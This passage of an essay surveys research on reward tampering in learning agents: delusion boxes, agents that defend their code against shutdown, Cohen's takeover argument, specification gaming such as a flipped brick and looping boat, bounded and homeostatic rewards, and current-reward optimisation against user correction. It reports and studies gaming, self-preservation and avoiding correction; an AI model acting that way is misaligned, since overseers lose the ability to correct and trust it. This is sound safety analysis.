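The prediction-seeking agent would choose to deceive its senses because a delusion box can make its observations easy to predict. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the programs that still fit, so the number of errors it makes before settling on a hypothesis is roughly the base-2 logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. The hypothesis that the world contains a delusion box somewhere is much less specific than a full description of the world, so it has more prior weight. If all the worlds with a box together had a weight of 1 in 1,000, and the true world alone had 1 in 2^100, the agent would need about 10 errors to become confident that there is a box and about 100 to learn the world. After about 10 errors, it could program the box to output the same image forever and make no more wrong predictions.

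The same inequality has the opposite effect on a knowledge-seeking agent. Observations that the agent has programmed itself fit every world that contains a box, so they can't distinguish between those worlds. In the example, ρ(h) would stay at 1 in 1,000 or more for as long as the agent watched its programmed observations, whereas observing the real world could lower it towards 1 in 2^100. The knowledge-seeking agent therefore leaves the box alone, or at least doesn't use it consistently; Ring and Orseau claim only the latter.

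Of the three agents that use the box, only the reinforcement-learning agent keeps its view of the room, because it can forge the reward and leave the rest of the image intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations.

### How much the arguments establish

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, says that the arguments for the three agents that use the box "are not complete proofs", although Ring and Orseau wrote them formally. Ring and Orseau themselves label their results "statements" with "arguments". Two gaps seem to matter. First, they assume that each learning agent has explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as the argument needs, without explaining why an agent that is doing well would look for a box. Second, the statement about knowledge covers only an idealised agent that already knows what its actions will lead to. Ring and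 Orseau expect the learning version to behave the same way but do not show it.

The arguments don't depend much on AIXI. Hibbard points out that they hold for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, so a more ordinary planner with the same utility function would have the same incentive to deceive its own senses.

The result that a knowledge-seeking agent would not use the delusion box is more fragile. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that it depends on the box being unable to generate random observations. A box that produced random static would satisfy an agent that seeks surprise, because no program predicts static and each frame rules out many programs. Hibbard also objects that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialised utility function, while designers want agents for many purposes, such as cleaning floors. He proposes computing utility from a learned model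 of the world instead of from observations.

### From self-deception to self-preservation

So far the agents lose nothing by using the box, because nothing in their world can harm them. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

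In one special case, the agent's program can be either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. The agent can still see the true observations alongside the forged reward, so it can watch for danger. An optimal agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while its code survives, and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. Its utility function is then the same as the survival agent's, so the two behave identically. In the household example, the robot would lose interest in the dirt but watch for anyone who might reinstall the camera driver.

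The equivalence depends on the replacement earning no reward. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the forged reward would continue without the original code, and the agent would have no reason to defend itself. Ring and Orseau believe the point applies more generally, which is plausible because most kinds of damage would interrupt the forgery.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents need information about threats, but using the box cuts them off from it. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating the threat or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it can't learn anything as a simpleton, but survival alone gains it nothing, so it still has to explore the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.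 This seems too strong, since what such an agent seeks has little in common with anything a designer would want done.

### Why observations can't separate the message from its meaning

Ring and Orseau define the reinforcement-learning agent as one that maximises the number in its observation, so one could object that their definition already implies that the agent will forge the number. Designers hope that an agent will instead treat the reward as evidence about something else, such as a clean floor, and pursue that. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent will not settle on this interpretation, because no observation can show that the reward was only evidence about something else.

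Cohen explains the argument with an example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the example, a magic box (unrelated to the delusion box) displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. This assumes away the problem of choosing the right reward. A camera points at the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward.

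The agent has to learn what produces its reward, and at least two models fit everything it has seen:

- On the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box.
- On the *proximal* model, the reward is the number that the camera sees.

An agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper has 0.9 written on it, the agent receives a reward of 0.9, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model in the same way, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

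The interviewers suggested training the agent on examples with the paper in place and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would have to send that message through some physical channel too, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "the number that the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is a little more complicated but still fits all the data. He allowed that enough such complications might make the proximal model too unwieldy for an agent to take seriously.

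An agent that has adopted the proximal model does best by keeping a 1 in the camera's view for as long as possible. One of the interviewers thought this would be fairly harmless, since hacking its own memory to record a high reward is surely easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that the hack alone is a poor plan because people would notice and shut the agent down. To keep the reward high, the agent would also have to prevent anyone from interfering, now or later, and guard against accidents such as a comet strike. Cohen's argument takes a different route but ends close to Ring and Orseau's survival result, because once the agent has secured its reward, the remaining risk is that someone takes it away.

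### Six assumptions

In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the assumptions behind the argument and gives odds on each. Assumptions 1 to 4 imply that the agent would test the two models and then tamper, and the other two imply that the tampering would be catastrophic.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Critics dispute this, on the grounds that a trained agent may never think about reward at all.
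2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it pays for information when the information is worth the cost. Cohen accepts that this can fail, since he has designed an agent for which it does.
3. The agent has no large built-in bias towards the distal model. This probably fails for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory in which a computer on planet Earth is simulating the game.
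4. Testing the two models is cheap. This may fail for a *myopic* agent, which cares only about, say, its next five rewards and can't afford to spend one of them on an experiment.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. Cohen thinks designers could break this assumption by sealing the agent and its operator in a room together, and ending the agent's period of concern before the door opens.
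6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win. The game here is control over the resources that keep the reward secure, and the weaker player is humanity.

Cohen deliberately chose odds that favor optimists. He gives a 40% chance that the assumption of rational planning fails for at least 40% of the very advanced agents that careless developers run, a 25% chance that the assumption of no bias fails for at least 35% of them, and a 30% chance that the assumption that an agent loses little by testing fails for at least 30%. But a few exceptions don't help much if one dangerous agent is enough to cause the harm, and he gives only a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption. These are one person's judgments, from an essay entered for a prize on this question.

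The deepest dispute is over the first assumption. Cohen's interviewer raised an argument, which he attributed to Alex Turner, that training selects agents by their reward without making them want reward, much as a breeder selects dogs that never learn they are in a breeding programme. Cohen asks how such an agent would cope with a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. He argues that it would have to work out from the score what counts as success and then pursue that, which he sees as no different from deliberately optimising reward.

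This is a good answer for agents that must learn what earns reward while they work. It is weaker for agents that stop learning after training, or whose task is narrow enough that habits suffice, as Cohen concedes. He expects that developers will want agents that continue to learn. Only experiments can show whether trained agents resemble these ideal ones.

### An agent that expects the worst

Two years before the argument about messages appeared, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already designed an agent that escapes it. A *pessimistic agent* keeps a set of possible models of the world, each weighted by how well it has predicted events so far. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best:

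$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here 𝓜^β is the set of models the agent takes seriously, and V is the return of policy π if model ν is true, scaled between 0 and 1.

Suppose the household robot could tape a picture of a clean floor over its lens. Its leading model, with a weight of 0.90, predicts that the tape will bring a reward of 1 forever. Another, with a weight of 0.06, predicts that the reward will drop to 0 forever, perhaps because the owner will switch the robot off. Sweeping has a value of 0.7 under both models. An ordinary agent averages over its models, values the tape at 0.9 or more, and uses it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 considers only the leading model and also uses the tape. With β = 0.95, it must also consider the second model, so it values the tape at 0 and sweeps.

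An agent like this tends not to try new things, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0, the agent lets the mentor act. They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

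Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, consider a model that agrees with the true one in every respect until E occurs, and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E occurs, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will keep taking the doomsday model seriously, and any plan that causes E will have a worst-case value of 0. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

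$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where w_E is the weight that the doomsday model had at the start. The designers don't need to be able to describe E, or even to have thought of it, provided that recognising E takes no more computation than the agent's models allow. This is a striking result, because most safety measures work only against failures that somebody anticipated.

A pessimistic agent falls outside Cohen's argument because it doesn't meet the assumption of rational planning. Putting a piece of paper over the lens is an experiment nobody has tried before, and a pessimistic agent won't try it just to find out what would happen. The agent does more than imitate its mentor, though. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives ½, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

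If the doomsday model starts with a weight of one in a million, guaranteeing a risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter say that a long period of acting under the mentor's control could raise the starting weights, but they acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and that the performance results hold only in the limit. The theorem protects only against unprecedented events, so if a child has already covered the lens, it doesn't apply to the lens being covered again. It also doesn't protect against catastrophes that the mentor causes. Asked on the podcast Hear This Idea what problem he was stuck on, Cohen said he was trying to get pessimistic reinforcement learning to work in practice, and that something wasn't working.

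## Is an agent safer if it is rewarded for reaching a target state?

A designer could reward an agent for reaching a particular state, such as a floor with no dirt on it, instead of changing how the agent plans, as pessimism does. An agent with a definite target may have less to gain from cheating than one whose score can always go higher. But a target alone is not enough, as Ring and Orseau show with a goal-seeking agent that forges the sight of its goal. The protection depends on how the designer ties the reward to the target.

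| Reward | What earns it in the household robot | Gaming | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal detector | A camera image with no dirt in it, once | Push the dirt under the sofa | Tape over the lens |
| Progress reward | Each patch of dirt picked up | Spill the dirt and pick it up again | Make the counter register pick-ups that never happened |
| Homeostatic reward | Any fall in a "need to clean" that builds up over time | Relieve the need with the easiest act that counts, over and over | Reset the stored need to zero |

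### The flipped brick

A goal detector is a rule that determines whether the agent has reached the target. If it gives a reward only once, a cleaning robot gains nothing by spilling dirt and cleaning it up again, but the design then depends on the rule being correct.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They first rewarded the agent only when the bricks were stacked, and it never learned the full task, because random movements almost never stack a brick.

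The researchers therefore added a smaller reward for grasping. The detector counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". In one version, the detector measured the height of the wrong point on the brick. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised that point, and collected the grasping reward without picking it up.

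Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues made the case well known in *Specification gaming* (2020). They wrote that the agent was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, which sounds as if a higher face earned more. One of them corrected this in the comments, explaining that the reward was a fixed amount and the bottom face only had to be above 3 cm. This explains why the agent didn't place the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have been harder and earned the same grasping reward.

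A fuller description of the goal would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

Popov and colleagues also trained the agent without the grasping reward. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by an already trained controller, so the agent often began close to the goal. With only the stacking reward, the agent then learned the task within a million steps in every training run. This suggests that designers add intermediate rewards, despite their loopholes, mainly because the final reward is hard to find by chance. However, the method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do most of the task.

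### Paying for progress

Another of Popov's agents did not stack the brick because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. In the published version of the reward, a stacked brick earns four times as much per step as a held one, so stacking would earn more overall despite a short gap. Unless the amounts were different when the fault appeared, the agent had failed to find the best policy.

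In other cases the best policy really is to avoid finishing. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. It went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) warn of a robot footballer that is rewarded for touching the ball, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score.

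Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this kind to progress rewards that lack a particular form. Let the *potential* Φ(s) be any number that depends only on the state, such as a measure of how close it is to the goal. A progress reward is *potential-based* if a move from s to s′ earns

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over T steps, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses:

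$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode, the progress reward adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return. This amount depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does afterwards. The progress reward therefore shifts the return of every policy equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, which meets even the strict condition in Skalse's theorem about stochastic policies.

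Suppose the household robot's potential is minus the number of dirty patches, and γ = 0.9. If the floor is clean and the robot spills one patch, it earns 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9. Picking the patch up on the next step earns 1, or 0.9 after discounting, so the loop earns nothing overall. If the robot instead earned 1 for each pick-up and had no penalty for spills, every loop would be worth 0.9.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that adding any other kind of reward for moving between states may change the best policy for the worse unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that Porteus had a similar result in 1975, and that the converse depends on an assumption about which moves between states are possible.

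*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robot learning has used simpler progress rewards that lack this guarantee. The guarantee preserves only the best policy for the original reward, so any faults in that reward remain. If the goal detector accepts a flipped brick, a potential-based reward may help the agent learn to flip the brick sooner.

The same arithmetic gives some protection against tampering. If the robot tapes over the lens and the potential jumps to its maximum, the false progress raises one reward but lowers later ones by exactly enough to cancel the gain. This protection lasts only while the program that does the subtraction remains intact.

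### A reward with a ceiling

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a reward that explains how needs such as hunger could shape what animals learn. Each internal variable, such as glucose or body temperature, has an ideal level called its *set point*. The *drive*, D, measures how far the animal's internal state h is from its set points, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

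$$r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1})$$

They proved that, with discounting, an animal that maximises this reward also minimises its total discounted deviation from the set points. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last states, so an animal that nearly starved halfway through would score as well as one that ate regularly, if both started and ended in the same states.

An animal can't immediately measure how much a meal nourishes it, so in their model it estimates this from taste. They use errors in this estimate to explain why animals overeat very palatable food, a behavior that resembles input tampering but occurs in nature.

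The reward also has a ceiling. Writing D_t for D(h_t), the return over T steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}(D_k-D_{k+1})=D_0-\sum_{k=1}^{T}w_k D_k$$

The weight w_k is γ^(k−1) − γ^k for every drive before the last, and γ^(T−1) for the last one. These weights add up to 1, so the return is the starting drive, D₀, minus a weighted average of all later drives. The drive can't be negative, so the return can't exceed D₀. For an agent with three needs that each start at 0.5 and a drive equal to the sum of their squares, the maximum return is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Resetting the needs can't push the return past this maximum, because a reset can't lower the drive below zero.

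Homeostatic reward is closely related to potential-based shaping. If the potential is −D, the potential-based reward is D_t − γD_{t+1}. The homeostatic reward equals this minus a small penalty, (1 − γ)D_{t+1}, for any need remaining after each step. The penalty gives the agent an incentive to keep its needs low along the way, so the reward favours some policies over others. If each of the three needs can rise to 1, the return can fall as low as −2.25. The ceiling therefore limits how much an agent can gain from the reward, but doesn't make the reward neutral.

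### Metoyer's reset action

Some researchers have proposed bounded, homeostatic rewards as safer to optimise, since they give an agent less reason to take extreme actions. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether capping the reward also protects it from exploitation.

The experiments used two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The task reward for success is close to 1 if the agent finishes early and falls to 0.1 at the time limit.

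The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A new view reduces the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door sets the matching need to zero. Metoyer used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm, to train agents on the task reward plus the homeostatic reward for 2 million steps per run.

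In some runs, an action that otherwise had no effect reset all three needs to zero. This is input tampering because it changes the numbers the reward function takes as input.

Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. The 80 runs covered four combinations of settings, and no combination had more than one success in 20 runs when the reset was available. In KeyCorridor, agents succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of 20 with it.

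In one DoorKey setting, agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward raised this to 20, but once the agents could satisfy their needs directly, only 1 run succeeded, fewer than with the task reward alone.

These agents behaved almost randomly. The DoorKey agents picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only about 15%. They chose the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14% for a completely random policy. They still collected 93% to 96% of the maximum homeostatic reward.

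### Why the best policy still opens the door

An agent that fails the task receives no task reward, so its total return for the episode is at most 0.75. To find out whether success gives a higher return, Metoyer computed the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each task. An agent that follows this solution, but also presses the reset at the start and perhaps again just before the goal, earns at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents earned about 0.7 in DoorKey.

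The best policy tampers only once or twice and then completes the task. On a simplified grid, Metoyer found that tampering adds at most 0.05 to the return. Analyzing the incentives would have revealed little wrong with this reward, so the failure lies in how PPO learns.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random policy presses the reset on about one step in seven, which keeps the needs low and earns nearly as much reward as the ceiling allows before the agent has learned anything. These frequent rewards then make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this account. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically early in training, but only 7 of the 77 runs that then failed showed signs of starting to learn the task.

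The finding that the best policy completes the task also depends on the task reward being separate from the needs and unaffected by the reset. If the homeostatic reward were the only reward, the best policy would be to press the reset whenever the needs rose. A ceiling limits how much reward the agent can get by tampering, but it gives the agent no reason to also do the task.

Charging for each press solved the problem in DoorKey:

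| Cost per press | Runs solved, of 20 | Steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

On the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. This threshold lies between the penalty that failed and the lowest one that worked, and Metoyer tested no values between those two. Like Osei's penalty for covering dirt, this one requires the designer to already know which action is the cheat.

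Agents without the reset sometimes gamed the reward by dropping the key and picking it up again. In DoorKey, 18 of 20 runs ended this way when the needs grew by 1/30 per step, but none of 20 did when they grew by 1/160. The gaming was also a failure of learning. When the needs grew even faster, these agents relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum, so they earned between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from their needs.

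### What Metoyer predicted wrongly

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 were wrong. The largest error was for the penalty of 0.1, where Metoyer expected agents to keep pressing and only 3 of 20 runs to succeed, but all 20 succeeded.

Most of the other failed predictions concerned the repeated key pick-ups. Metoyer expected them in 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs at the fastest growth rate, but they appeared only briefly during training, and no run ended with them. A formula for predicting the habit from the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight on the needs also failed. Another hypothesis was that agents fall into the habit before they first find the goal, so starting them near the goal early in training should have prevented it. But 10 of 20 runs still ended with the habit, compared with 9 of 20 without the change.

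Metoyer also expected needs that build up again to speed up learning by putting the agent under time pressure, but they did not. The benefit seems to have come from rewarding the agent for the key and the door, which are steps towards the goal. The homeostatic reward therefore seems to work more like a reward for progress than a general motive to explore.

The main result held in every planned comparison between a free reset and no reset, and differences as large as 0 against 20 are very unlikely to be chance. It is less clear how far the result extends, because it comes from a single author, two small grid worlds and one algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. The bonus PPO gives for keeping choices varied never changed, and it is an obvious possible cause of the agents' nearly random behavior. Metoyer also calculated the best policies after the experiments, and for an agent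 that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 patch.

### Does the agent ever have a reason to stop?

A target is appealing partly because the agent might reach it and then stop, but a one-off reward doesn't ensure this. Suppose the household robot earns 1 if the floor is clean at noon, and by eleven o'clock it is 99% sure of success. If another inspection would raise this to 99.5% without any penalty, the robot should inspect again, and then look for another way to raise the figure. Stopping is never the better choice while the robot can still improve its chances. Once it can't, stopping earns the same reward as anything else that leaves the floor clean.

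In experiments, the episode usually ends when the agent reaches the target state, so the designer's program stops the agent. If the agent is rewarded for *staying* there, it also has to guard the state.

A penalty for each action gives the robot a reason to stop inspecting. Suppose each inspection carries a penalty of 0.001 and halves the remaining chance of dirt. The first four inspections are worth 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and 0.000625 before the penalty, so the robot makes three and stops. However, the penalty has to reflect what the owner minds. A flat penalty per action would barely discourage the robot from locking the owner out of the kitchen until noon, which may take a single action and do more to keep the floor clean than any number of inspections.

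Alternatively, the designer could give full reward to any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. The robot may then stop once it reaches 99%, but it has no reason to prefer stopping to locking the owner out, because both plans earn full reward. The reward also depends on the robot's own estimate of its chances, which it might be able to edit.

Homeostatic reward does better at discouraging overconsumption. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that eating past its set point increases an animal's drive and earns it a negative reward, so the animal has a reason to stop. This limits how much the agent consumes, but not how hard it works to protect its supply.

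In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent received a cue an hour before a dose of alcohol that would lower its body temperature, and it learned to warm itself up in advance. This is sensible for an animal, but a robot rewarded for keeping dirt near a set point would have the same kind of reason to act before a disturbance arrives, for example by keeping out visitors with muddy shoes.

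## Does judging plans by present values and a world model stop tampering?

A ceiling on the reward limits how much an agent can gain by tampering. Two other changes to the definition of reward are meant to remove the gain entirely, and a designer can make either one without the other. The household robot gains from taping over its lens because its reward function scores the image rather than the room. *Model-based utility* instead scores the robot's model of the room. The robot gains from rewriting its scoring code because it expects the new code to score whatever happens next. Under *current-reward optimisation*, the robot scores every plan with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function later.

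### Scoring the model instead of the image

Hibbard arrived at model-based utility by considering how people avoid fooling themselves. While writing, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he used his mental model of them to judge that they were reasonably happy.

His definition has two steps. The agent first finds the model q* that best explains its history h of actions and observations:

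$$q^{*}=\arg\max_{q}\,P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here P(h | q) is the probability that model q would produce those observations in response to those actions, and ρ(q) is the model's prior weight, which is larger for simpler models. The agent then scores the states of that model. It can't be sure which sequence of states z the model went through, so it averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q^{*})\,u_{q^{*}}(h,z)$$

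If the robot's utility is 1 when the kitchen is clean and 0 otherwise, and its model gives an 80% chance that the kitchen is clean, its expected utility is 0.8. Taping a picture of a clean kitchen over its camera lens doesn't raise this figure. The history includes the robot's actions, so an accurate model attributes the new image to the tape.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent can directly observe a bit that behaves like a coin tossed every four steps. At each step the agent predicts the coin's next state, and it can also replace its view of the coin with any image it likes. If its utility depended on matching the coin it *sees*, it could forge a view that matched every prediction and score 1 each time. Hibbard's utility function instead refers to the coin in the agent's model. An agent that leaves its view unaltered predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half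 the time on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it forges its view and has to guess.

The agent keeps observing because observations improve its predictions, but this motive can be weak. In the coin example, one observation every four steps is enough. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned an accurate model needs no further observations. It would then neither gain nor lose by tampering with them. He offers the two examples as demonstrations and does not prove that a broad class of agents behaves this way.

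### Describing something the agent has yet to learn

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has a model for it to refer to. In a model learned from camera images, dirt might correspond to one variable, to a pattern across thousands of them, or to nothing. Hibbard proposes that the designer supply a description, such as text, pictures or recordings, and that an algorithm match it to something in the model once the agent has learned one. During a training period, the agent follows a different utility function that only motivates it to learn. If the agent keeps learning afterwards, the match may change.

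In his other example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits exactly one of the three variables in the learned model. If it fitted none, or more than one, the agent would not work properly. A more realistic description might refer to a named person's health, and the agent would have to recognise both the person and what counts as health. Hibbard leaves the problem of matching descriptions with parts of the model to research on recognition. He accepts that the approach can't work when the designer knows nothing about the environment, but argues that a reward based on observations also requires some knowledge of it. This is a fair reply, though it is much easier to write a program that scores an image than one that finds dirt in an unfamiliar model.

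The approach also needs the model to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But a planner searches for the plan its model rates most highly, so it can seek out errors it would rarely meet by chance.

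The same note explains why Hibbard doesn't take methamphetamine. His world model predicts that addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his relationship with his wife, both of which he cares about now. Besides a world model, the argument requires him to judge the future by his present motives, which is the idea behind current-reward optimisation. If he judged it by the motives he would have once addicted, he could foresee the same change and welcome it.

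### Judging the future by today's reward function

Write Θ_t for the reward function in force at time t, and S_t for the state. At time k, a standard agent plans to maximise the first of these sums, and a current-reward agent plans to maximise the second:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript on Θ. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls an agent "hedonistic" if it judges future outcomes by the utility function it will have then.

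Hibbard proved that an agent which judges policies by its present utility function won't replace that function. The agent has already chosen the best available policy by that function, so no replacement could lead to a policy with a higher value by the same standard. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program.

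Everitt and colleagues illustrate current-reward optimisation in a gridworld called Rocks and Diamonds, where an agent pushes objects into a goal area. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses a version in which a diamond in the goal area earns +1 per step and a rock earns −1. A switch in the grid changes the reward for a rock to +10, although the designers still want diamonds.

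Suppose 20 steps remain. The agent needs 5 steps to deliver a diamond, which leaves 15 steps of reward. It needs 8 steps to flip the switch and deliver a rock, which leaves 12.

| Plan | Scored by the reward function in force at each step | Scored by the present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 15 | 15 |
| Flip the switch, then deliver a rock | 120 | −12 |

A standard agent flips the switch because it expects a reward of 120 for doing so. A current-reward agent judges both plans by its present reward function. It delivers the diamond because flipping the switch would leave an unwanted rock in the goal area for 12 steps.

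### Protecting the reward function or ignoring changes to it

The agent could also flip the switch and still deliver the diamond, which would earn 13 by the present reward function if it took 7 steps. But a current-reward agent checks its reward function again at every step, so after flipping the switch it would go for a rock. Everitt and colleagues call this reversal *time inconsistency* (TI) and distinguish two kinds of agent by whether they plan for it.

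A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later self will go for the rock. It values flipping the switch at −12, which is 27 worse than delivering the diamond directly, so it has a strong reason to keep its reward function unchanged. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would still pursue diamonds after the flip. It values flipping the switch at 13, which is only 2 worse than the direct route, entirely because of the detour. If the switch lay on the shortest path to the diamond, this agent would step on it and then start collecting rocks.

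The TI-considering agent looks safer here because the present reward function happens to be correct. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version in which it is wrong at the start and rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The agent's reward function is corrected if the agent passes a tile that represents the user, and other tiles let the agent edit the function itself. The best plan for each kind of agent is different:

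- A standard agent edits the function so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds, and then collects both.
- A TI-considering agent avoids the user and the editing tiles, and collects rocks.
- A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor edits the function. It passes the user on its way, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

However, the TI-ignoring agent doesn't seek correction. If the user stood far from its route, it would presumably collect rocks too. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. As long as designers still expect to find mistakes in their reward functions, letting the user change them seems more important.

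Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and that some variants of SARSA may be TI-considering. Q-learning values an action on the assumption that the best actions will follow it, while SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes next.

### Finding incentives with causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues derive these results from *causal influence diagrams*, which can rule out an incentive without any calculation of returns. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards, and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value at the arrow's source when it decides.

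An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow represents a possible effect, and the actual effect may be zero.

Designers want the agent to use the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, from the first action to the next state and then to the reward. All three kinds of agent have this path, but they differ in the paths that pass through Θ₂, the reward function at the second step.

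| Agent | Path through Θ₂ | Possible reason to influence Θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ | To raise the reward directly |
| TI-considering | A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ | To control its own later actions |
| TI-ignoring | None | None |

Current-reward optimisation removes the arrow from Θ₂ to the rewards, because Θ₁ determines all of them. The agent might do better if Θ₁ were different, but Θ₁ was set before the agent acted, so no decision has an arrow to it. Ignoring time inconsistency also removes the arrow from Θ₂ to the agent's next action.

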